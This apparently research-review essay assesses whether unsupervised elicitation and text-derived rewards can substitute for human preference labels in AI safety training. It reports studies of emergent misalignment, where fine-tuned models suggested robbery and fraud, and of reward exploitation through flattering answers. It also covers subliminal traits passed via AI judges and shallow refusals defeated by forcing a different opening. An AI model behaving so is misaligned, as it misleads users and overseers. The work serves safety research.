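| "Stop whining and shoot it." | 0 | 0 |
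| New reply: "I'm so sorry you can't sleep. Perhaps put something in its food?" | 0 | 1 |

The two rules give the same results on the whole corpus but different results on the new reply. A language model trained on the politeness rule could learn to recommend poison in polite language. A bigger corpus would contain some polite bad advice, which would show that politeness and good advice are different features, but not which one to reward.

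### A proof for one method

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a version of this for contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced CCS as a way to find out what a model knows without using labels. It turns each question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activations for both. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into probabilities, by minimising the sum over all questions of

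$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\, p^-\}^2.$$

Here $p^+$ is the probability that the "yes" text is true, and $p^-$ is the same for the "no" text. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero for any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions. If the question is whether a reply is acceptable, then harmlessness, politeness and having an even number of letters all give zero loss. The proof shows only that such rules exist. A real probe can use only what is in the activations, so it may be unable to express most of them, but the loss still gives no reason to expect it to learn the right one.

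CCS also doesn't determine which end of the feature it finds means "true". Researchers settle that by checking the answers against known labels. Without this small human input, the probe might have true and false reversed.

### When the common answer is wrong

A method that rewards what is common in text does badly on hostile forums, as ISAAC did on heavily unsafe data. Social bias is a subtler case, because text records both how people live and how they think people ought to live. Alizadeh and colleagues used a human-rights test that puts each statement in two forms, such as "poor people have the right to own property" and "poor people should have the right to own property". Every model they tested made fewer errors on the second form. They conclude that models have learned people's aspirations to avoid bias. That may be right, but the first form is also partly a factual claim. Some groups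 don't have some of these rights in some countries, and a model that describes this accurately fails the test. Adding "should" prompts the model to answer from what people approve of instead of what happens, but a person has to decide to add it.

Frequency is also a misleading signal when a falsehood is popular. TruthfulQA, a set of questions from 2021, exploits language models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions. Farquhar's team used it to test unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved, on the same questions with the same model, when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoided common myths. Training on labels from a later method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), can match training on the true labels for TruthfulQA, as Alizadeh and colleagues note. Models can therefore represent the truth even when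 the falsehood is popular, which supports eliciting that knowledge rather than sampling the most likely answer. However, the questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers.

### When another feature stands out

Elicitation can work even when the right answer is uncommon, but only if the right feature is prominent. Farquhar's team tested this by giving Chinchilla film reviews and using CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods to sort them into positive and negative. All three worked well. When the researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many runs of CCS, which differed only in their random starting points.

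Real text rarely has such an obvious distraction, so the researchers next added the opinion of a character called Alice, who called each review positive or negative at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review, though they may only have learned whether the word in Alice's sentence matched the word in the proposed answer. In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on every other topic. The simpler methods mostly answered correctly.

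A classifier trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but the unsupervised methods found something else first. The Alice results are the most worrying for safety. A model that predicts internet text well needs some representation of what many groups believe, and each group's moral outlook may be fairly consistent. A search for a consistent standard could therefore return the outlook of a political faction or a fictional character.

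*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing the distraction first. It sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, which should cancel a difference such as Banana versus Shed. But the paper also points out that CCS relies on the unstated assumption that once the most prominent feature is gone, the next one must be knowledge. Removing politeness, for example, might leave sarcasm or length as the most prominent feature.

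More realistic tests have given similar results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked the Llama 3.1 8B base model about political leaning, every method identified it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method still sorted the statements by politics. Likewise, when the researchers asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexual explicitness.

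The team also tested how much prominence matters by adding distractions to mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution. Saying that a character agreed with one solution lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. All of these methods were prompts or probes, so fine-tuning might do better.

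In another of their experiments, methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The safety majority assumption requires harmful examples to be uncommon, but a method that looks for the difference between safe and harmful text needs enough examples of both, so a corpus that suits one approach may not work for the other.

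### Good and bad characters from the same text

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way could make it misbehave much more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused this effect.

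In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

The model could not have learned about Ponzi schemes from data about car maintenance. The most plausible source is pretraining, which included text about many kinds of dishonest people. A reinforcement learning experiment strengthens this argument, because broad misalignment emerged even though the grader gave a reasoning model only a number for each answer, with higher numbers for worse advice. A number can't describe a villain, so the training probably drew on one that the model had already learned.

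Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the effect in this way. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training changes its estimate of which one the assistant is. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the assistant is careful and 1% sure that it is malicious. A careful assistant inserts a security hole without being asked once in a thousand times, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one such example, the odds are

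$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 5,$$

or about five to one that the assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the odds would hardly change. This would explain why educational examples did no damage. Real fine-tuning is much slower than this calculation, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the model of characters accounts for an assistant's behaviour.

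Wang's team looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after the bad training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active in web text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o talk like a comic villain, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

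The same corpus seems to have supplied the good character too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the features that the bad training had weakened. The feature that weakened most responds to clear, practical explanations on web pages, and in chat transcripts it is strongest where the assistant starts to speak. Restoring it cut misaligned answers to below 1% in every model tested. Some of those web pages may be copies of ChatGPT's answers, so this isn't clean evidence about human writing.

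*Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains this differently, arguing that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. That explanation seems incomplete, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the standard one when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on it. That version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so the fine-tuning may have weakened its helpful character as well as strengthening a harmful one. The fall in OpenAI's assistant feature suggests that both happen.

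### How far can researchers trace the villains to web pages?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the kind of text behind the harmful characters. They identified features that caused misalignment in four openly available models, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated those features. Fan pages about villains, stories of domination, accounts of abuse, and political blogs full of mockery ranked near the top. Some adult pages also ranked highly because of their pushy advertising language, so the features respond partly to writing style and not only to harm.

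The ranking shows only an association, and the documents came from a public corpus that may differ from the models' training data. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the documents. Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on lightly cleaned human-written documents, gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of all answers in the run with that rate were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with under a tenth of the answers incoherent. With questions and answers based on random documents, the rate was 4.0%.

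Training on text about villains was therefore not enough to make an assistant behave like one. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone training on raw text, but it doesn't rule out raw text as the source of the villainous character. A page about a villain describes a character, while a question with a cruel answer shows the assistant acting as that character. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. However, language models write differently from people, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the format.

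Some evidence also comes from before the fine-tuning stage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a pretrained model's activations on the test questions and could predict from them how aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data, using artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version. For a hard task, raising the misaligned share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100% made the effect of later bad training spread further to other areas. The effect there rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect in the area of training. For an easy task, the share made almost no difference. These toy tasks are very different from villains in text, but the researchers controlled the cause themselves.

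If this account is right, pretraining produces both the careful adviser and the comic villain, and something else has to determine which one the model writes as. A base model may represent cruelty as well as it represents kindness.

### Whose values does the text record?

Even if a method reliably found decent behaviour, it would be decent by the standards of the people who wrote the text, and those standards vary. In the Reddit sample from Tufa's team, toxic comments were about eight times as common in Turkish as in German, so a method that follows the majority would start from a different mixture of toxic and non-toxic comments in each language. The gap may reflect who uses Reddit in each language more than any difference in national values.

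The period a corpus comes from also matters. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Training on the old names evidently led the model to write as a nineteenth-century speaker. Such a speaker would presumably also hold views about women and foreigners that were common then. A corpus from that time could therefore meet the safety majority assumption by the standards of its day and still offend most readers now.

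The benchmarks used to check these methods have the same limitation. Norm Bank, on which ICM did so well, contains about 1.7 million moral judgements. Its creators present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. Some of the longer ETHICS cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A high score on either benchmark shows that a model agrees with its contributors.

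The confidence of label-free methods also gives little indication of whether they are judging facts or contested values. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. An ideal method would score the arithmetic confidently and put the political claims near the middle of the scale. Every label-free method they tested scored the political claims roughly as confidently as the arithmetic.

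Researchers could test whether ICM finds widely shared judgements by giving the same moral cases to one base model in several languages, and to models trained on text from different decades. Judgements that stayed the same would probably be widely shared. If they changed with the language or the decade, developers would have to choose whose text to use, and that choice would require much of the human judgement that ICM was supposed to make unnecessary.

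### The people who don't reply

What people write also differs from what they would want an assistant to say. Someone who disapproves of a question on a forum usually moves on without writing anything.

Suppose 1,000 people read a post asking how to break into a neighbour's shed, and 980 disapprove while 20 are happy to help. If 1% of those who disapprove object and half of those happy to help post instructions, the page will have about ten objections and ten sets of instructions. The replies are then evenly split, although 98% of readers disapprove. The safety majority assumption can therefore fail for the replies even when it is true of the readers.

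An assistant can't stay silent like that, because it has to answer every message. Most people would want a short refusal here, perhaps with an offer to help find a locksmith if the shed is the user's own. Ordinary text probably contains few replies like that, and Maini's team had to generate the ones it used.

Web text seems to be a much better source for an assistant's helpful manner than for its refusals. OpenAI lists the ten features that best restored good behaviour in GPT-4o. Most concern explaining, answering questions or giving advice, and none of the descriptions mentions declining a request. Vetter and colleagues found a feature for safety warnings in Qwen 2.5 7B, and strengthening it cut misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5% after the model was trained on bad medical advice. But that model had already been through its developers' instruction training, which may be where the feature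 came from.

### How much guidance would settle the choice?

Defenders of label-free methods can reply that the most prominent feature is often the moral one. In the news comments, toxicity was so prominent that it obscured another feature, which is what a developer looking for toxicity would want. On most parts of ETHICS, models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on human labels. For questions about duties and fairness, ICM raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from about 58% to 80%.

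This reply is reasonable for clear moral questions, but ETHICS makes the search easier than it would be in ordinary text. Its creators filtered it to reduce misleading cues, so a method had fewer features other than morality to find. Forum posts mix morality with politics, sarcasm and group loyalty, the distractions that misled the methods in Canavan's tests.

A little human guidance may be enough, but only if people label cases on which the possible rules disagree. In the barking dog table, one label on the reply that politely recommends poison would rule out politeness. Labelling the first four replies, or a million more like them, would rule out neither politeness nor harmlessness, because both rules give those replies the same labels. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so ten labels could in principle pick one rule out of about a thousand.

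Wang's experiments show that a few examples can largely correct a model that already knows the alternatives. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. With good health advice, the figure was 0.5%. Canavan's team added labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but this only partly solved the problem. That isn't surprising, since knowing which of two numbers is larger doesn't help separate truth from political leaning.

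A written principle might replace those few labels, as the word "harmless" did for ICM. But most methods returned political leaning even when asked for factual correctness, so describing the target is sometimes not enough. Larger models may follow the description better than the 8B model in that test.

Human labels don't uniquely determine the target either. Labels for the first four replies would fit both rules, just as the raw text did. Annotators also disagree with one another, and two reward models can get the same score on a human-labelled benchmark while making different kinds of errors. Accurate labels may be impossible to get for systems that know more than their annotators. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unclear whether this problem is easier or harder than identifying the right feature without labels.

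Unlike a corpus, people can judge a new case when it comes up. To find the cases worth judging, a developer could extract several scoring rules from the same unlabelled text and search for replies to which the rules give conflicting scores, such as the polite recommendation of poison. The developer could then ask people about only those replies.

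## What do human preference labels add that raw text does not?

Developers who ask people to judge the replies on which two scoring rules disagree are already collecting human feedback, and RLHF collects it on a much larger scale. To find out what the extra labels add, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without them and compare the results, which very few have done for safety.

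Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), who are not the Chen team that criticised the endogenous reward, make the closest comparison in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They tested several versions of Llama 2 on the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The 7B base model gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests and the 13B base model to 80%. Meta's chat versions, which had gone through RLHF, gave none. The URIAL prompt, which contains principles and worked answers, reduced the base models' rates to 7% and 5%.

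A page of human-written text therefore achieved about nine tenths of what RLHF did on these requests. However, AdvBench's requests are blunt, and people trying to get around a refusal usually disguise theirs. The prompt also did much less for other abilities. With URIAL, the 7B model solved 4.9% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 23.0% for the chat version.

The table compares RLHF with five alternatives. Where it gives two numbers, one is for the alternative and the other is for a model trained on preferences. "Not run" means that nobody seems to have published the comparison.

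| | RLHF | ISAAC | Web-trained reward | Endogenous reward | URIAL prompt | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Preference labels, usually example answers too | Choice of corpus and settings | Choice of mathematical pages | Choice of model and prompt | Principles and a few worked answers | A one-sentence criterion, prompts and response pairs |
| Computation | Train a reward model, then the language model | Cluster the corpus, then train | Train a reward model briefly, then the language model | Score with the existing model, then train | A longer prompt for every question | Search for labels, then proceed as in RLHF |
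| Who decides the target | Annotators and those who instruct them | The most common kind of reply | Whoever wrote the next passage | Writers of the training text | Author of the prompt | Author of the criterion, as the model reads it |
| Safety | Baseline | Not run | Not run on a model's own answers | 91.2% against 95.7% when judging others' responses | Toxicity score of 0 against 0 | Higher than with human labels |
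| Helpfulness | Baseline | Not run | 42.0% against 43.9% on MATH | 84.7% against 69.5% when judging chat | 4.9% against 23.0% on GSM8K | Higher on chat, lower on mathematics and code |
| Hostile prompts | 0% harmful on AdvBench | Not run | Not run | Not run | 7% harmful against 0% | Not reported separately |
| Known failure | Noisy labels, exploitable scores | Bland replies, amplified hostile majorities | Mistakes relevance for quality | Depends on exact wording | Weak at reasoning | Misses standards the model doesn't already have |

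ICM's results look the best, but Wen and colleagues scored them with a reward model made by Anthropic. They also report that their assistant learned faster during reinforcement learning than the one trained using human labels. Nobody seems to have tested either assistant with disguised harmful requests.

Example answers are another possible replacement for preference labels. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to score the example answers above the language model's own attempts, then train the language model to get higher scores, and repeat both steps. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, but the main comparisons don't include RLHF. One of the two datasets, UltraChat, consists of conversations that ChatGPT wrote, so it carries the effects of earlier human feedback.

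### The superficial alignment hypothesis

URIAL's success suggests that a base model can already respond like a careful assistant and only needs to be prompted to do so. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

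"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65B LLaMA model fine-tuned on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. People rated the model's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of comparisons, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%.

There were few examples, but people chose them with great care. Most came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and only Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 were used. The most popular answers on Reddit were often jokes or trolling, so the researchers didn't trust votes there and picked examples by hand. Such votes are a problem for any method that treats the most popular reply as the standard.

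Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a request. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. When Chen's team fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 models on the LIMA data, harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 66% to 84% for the 7B model and from 80% to 82% for the 13B. The examples probably taught these models to follow requests but included too few refusals to teach them which requests to decline.

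Even if training only selects a style, the examples have to show the right one. A model trained on a thousand examples of a helpful style can still fail to learn a safe style, because the two are different.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tests whether a few examples are enough for other abilities. When Llama and Mistral models were fine-tuned on growing amounts of data, formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

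### How much information is missing?

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms, since nobody had defined how little training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the question with a measurement. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score $\delta$ on a task $T$, when the program can use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model for free:

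$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many tasks that would need a very long program without the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers build programs and measure their lengths, each of which is an upper limit on the shortest length. A program is a short script plus whatever it uses to adapt the model, which may be a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights.

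Some of the programs are remarkably short. The base versions of the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Getting the best out of a base model takes much more. For Olmo3 7B, it took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the instruction-following test. With the post-trained version of the same model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, so post-training had already supplied most of what the base model lacked. (Its training data included examples for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference.)

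A yes-or-no preference label carries at most one bit. If safety were like school mathematics, a few thousand clean labels could in principle carry as much information as the 4,358-bit program. If the hypothesis is right, alignment would be cheaper because most labels, though not all, would be unnecessary.

In practice, the saving could be smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data needed to find it. Finding a 50-word prompt, for example, may require testing hundreds of others on labelled examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also didn't test a safety task, which would need a human standard for scoring the answers.

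*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* also shows that a small change to a model does not imply a small number of labels. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights frozen and trained between 256 and 16,384 additional numbers that adjust its internal activations. This was competitive with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The tasks were answering from supplied evidence, writing with a chosen sentiment, and summarising. But the method still learned from preference pairs, and the models had already had instruction training or similar fine-tuning.

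Zhang and colleagues also distinguish being able to produce a behaviour from producing it reliably. Suppose a base model declines a dangerous request 30% of the time. It has a 97% chance of declining at least once in ten attempts, so it is clearly able to decline. But a user sees only one answer, and 70% of the time that answer is dangerous. Safety requires reliability, so labels are useful even if they only make an existing behaviour reliable.

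### What safety training changes

Safety looks more superficial than mathematics in Chen's main experiment. The researchers trained only the base model's last layer, which turns internal activations into scores for the next token, to imitate the chat model's output. Harmful answers on AdvBench fell to zero for both model sizes, the same as after full RLHF. On the math benchmark GSM8K, the 7B model recovered only about half of the chat model's improvement over the base model.

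The base model's activations must therefore already carry enough information to tell AdvBench's requests from mathematics problems. But the new layer learned to refuse from a model that people had trained to refuse, not from raw text. The change also wasn't small, since Llama 2 7B's last layer has about 131 million weights. It was superficial in that it came at the end of the network, but that doesn't mean it needed little information.

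The base and chat models differed mainly in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. Similarly, *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes a small aligned model's predictions into those of another model, reports that mixing at only three steps captured more than 92% of the safety gain. These results make sense because once an answer begins with "I can't help with that", ordinary next-token prediction will usually continue the refusal.

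Refusals are fragile if safety depends on the opening words, because someone who can force a different opening may get the dangerous answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues for protecting the early tokens during later fine-tuning for this reason. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons a model relied on for reasoning made its reasoning much worse but hardly changed its safety behaviour, which suggests that the model was reacting to surface signs of harm.

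A survey called *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that evidence from selected models is compatible with the hypothesis that safety training only switches on a style, but does not establish it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse. Training on examples that reason about safety produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. The choice of method should matter less if training merely selected one ready-made refusal mechanism. No method produced refusals that were both robust and easy to correct without weakening the model's other abilities.

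Other results suggest that a little guidance can make a model much safer. *SaRO* (2025) reports that an unaligned base model became significantly safer when its prompt included detailed reasoning about safety. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model trained only to be helpful on examples that followed a written constitution made it safer, even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the examples. The hypothesis predicts this kind of generalisation, which would let developers label only some kinds of harm.

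### What goes wrong with human labels

Labels also have problems, some of which are good reasons to look for a substitute. The most obvious is noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noise with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. Performance still followed the same general trend, though the researchers think noisy labels require more comparisons. A simple calculation shows why. If a third of labels were flipped at random, each would carry at most about 0.08 bits of information, so matching one clean label would take around 12 of them.

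Preference labels are hard to clean. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, using Llama 3 8B. The best method removed a pair if most of six existing reward models scored the rejected response higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this raised the trained model's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5. Flipping the same labels instead lowered it to 3.2. Flipping should have helped if the labels were simply wrong, so many of them were probably close calls or depended on a value that the reward models didn't capture.

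The result is also unstable. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected, a smaller and seemingly safer change, cut the average reward to 3.3. Another reward model produced these scores, so they may partly measure how well the reward models agree.

A reward taken from text avoids annotators' mistakes but has its own noise. Fan's "true" continuations sometimes run into an unrelated page, and forum replies include jokes, misunderstandings and spam. Text is plentiful enough to average out random errors like these, but more text won't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for common wordings.

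Annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose three annotators compare replies to the person bothered by a neighbour's barking dog: talk to the neighbour (A), call the council (B), or buy earplugs (C). One ranks them A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference for each pair, although the real figure is 67%. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways the model can misdescribe people's preferences.

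A reward derived from text has this same weakness, because it also gives each reply a single score. It may hide disagreement even more, since a developer with labels can see that annotators disagreed and ask them why, while a corpus seldom records what its readers would have said about the same reply.

### Optimising too hard

Every reward model scores some responses wrongly, and optimisation favours the responses it scores too highly. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that makes the reward model wrongly score it 10, while the best honest responses score about 3. If we sample N responses and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection), the chance of keeping a flattering response is 0.4% when N = 4 and 63% when N = 1,000. The same reward model can therefore work well under light selection and fail under heavy selection. RLHF penalises moving away from the starting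 model partly to limit this problem.

Training a reward on unlabelled text does not protect it from the same problem. A likelihood reward, for instance, already favours repetitive text. Fan's team tried best-of-N only up to 32, where an answer with a flaw as rare as the one above would be selected about 3% of the time. A fair comparison would optimise a text-trained reward and a human-trained one equally hard, and have people judge the answers at each stage.

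Human labellers can also favour answers that sound good over answers that are true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A labeller may prefer a response that agrees with them, and a model trained on enough such choices would learn to flatter.

A reward based on which passage follows which involves no annotators, so it might avoid the pressure to please them. But it doesn't favour truth either, and unsupervised elicitation can pick up a character's opinion instead of the right answer, as it did in Farquhar's experiments. Nobody seems to have measured whether assistants trained on text-based rewards agree with users' false beliefs more or less often than RLHF models do.

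### When a model does the judging

AI feedback lies between human labels and raw text. People write principles, a trained model compares responses according to them, and its judgments replace annotators' choices. This removes most of the labelling, but people still set the standard, and the model has usually already learned from human feedback. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data often rely on language models as judges, so a dataset of "preferences" may contain few human choices.

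Zhou and colleagues compared annotators on 50 examples, counting ties as half. Crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. Two of the paper's authors agreed with each other 78% of the time. So on everyday questions of helpfulness, GPT-4 was about as good a substitute for a human annotator as another person would be.

AI judges do much worse when style and substance conflict. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 8B model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics model solved 46.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 14.7% for the LIMA model. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics model's on 0.24%, apparently because the LIMA answers read like a chatbot's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges assessing safety may rely on signs such as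 whether the response contains a refusal. It also argues that the superficial alignment hypothesis encouraged people to think human feedback was dispensable, which made AI judges seem a realistic alternative.

Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge doesn't correct its bias. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a judge that favours long responses. Without some unbiased human judgements for comparison, more data only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise. The same is true of rewards derived from text.

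*PolicyAlign* (2026) compares several of these approaches on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Before further training, harmful requests succeeded an average of 19.3% of the time across four tests. Reinforcement learning with a written safety policy and fine-tuning on example answers each cut this to 5.6%. On XSTest, which checks that models still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, the score fell from 92.0 to 79.4 with the policy and to 73.2 with the examples. *AlphaAlign* (2025), which tries to draw out the model's existing awareness of safety with very little supervision, allowed 6.1% of harmful requests and scored 82.4 on XSTest. A written standard or light supervision can therefore work about as well as example answers, at least for a model that has already had instruction training.

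### Hidden traits in preference labels

A judge may also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the responses it compares. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, demonstrate this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a student and a judge. The student, which has no special instructions, writes five continuations of a list of numbers. The judge's instructions tell it that it loves cats. For each continuation $c$ of a prompt $p$, the researchers compute

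$$\Delta s = \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{loves cats}, p) - \log p_{\text{judge}}(c \mid \text{neutral}, p).$$

The highest-scoring continuation becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. Nothing in the numbers refers to animals. After DPO training on these pairs, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points on the researchers' scale, compared with a control. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect was similar for lions and weaker for pandas, and in some cases it grew after another round of training.

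The researchers describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison. That seems too low, because the judge picks the best and worst of five continuations, which it can do in 20 ways, or about 4.3 bits. A judge that only compared two responses chosen by someone else could pass on less information. The experiment also used the same model for both roles and needed access to the judge's probabilities. Most AI judges give written verdicts instead, and tests with those are still preliminary.

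Even so, the result matters for label-free methods, because several of them also use a model's probabilities to decide what to reward. The endogenous reward uses those probabilities directly, and ICM uses them to choose labels. If the scoring model has an unwanted trait, the model trained on its scores could inherit it, and a person reading the training data might find nothing wrong. Human annotators have biases too, but they are unlikely to leave patterns that only a copy of the same network can pick up. Using a different kind of model as the judge might reduce the risk, though Magistrali's team hasn't yet tested that.

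### What developers use

In published accounts, developers describe combining these methods. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements, according to Wen and colleagues. Wen's team compared ICM with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, but presented ICM as research, not as the way Anthropic trains its released assistants.

In their 2026 experiments, Anthropic and OpenAI likewise used documents about well-behaved AI to supplement later training, not replace it. Such reports contain little information about how many human labels are used to train a current model, or how many of the other labels come from AI judges.

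No developer appears to have released an assistant that relies on raw text alone for safety. The closest equivalent is a base model, which many developers publish for researchers and other companies to build on. Llama 2's base models gave harmful answers to most of the requests in AdvBench.
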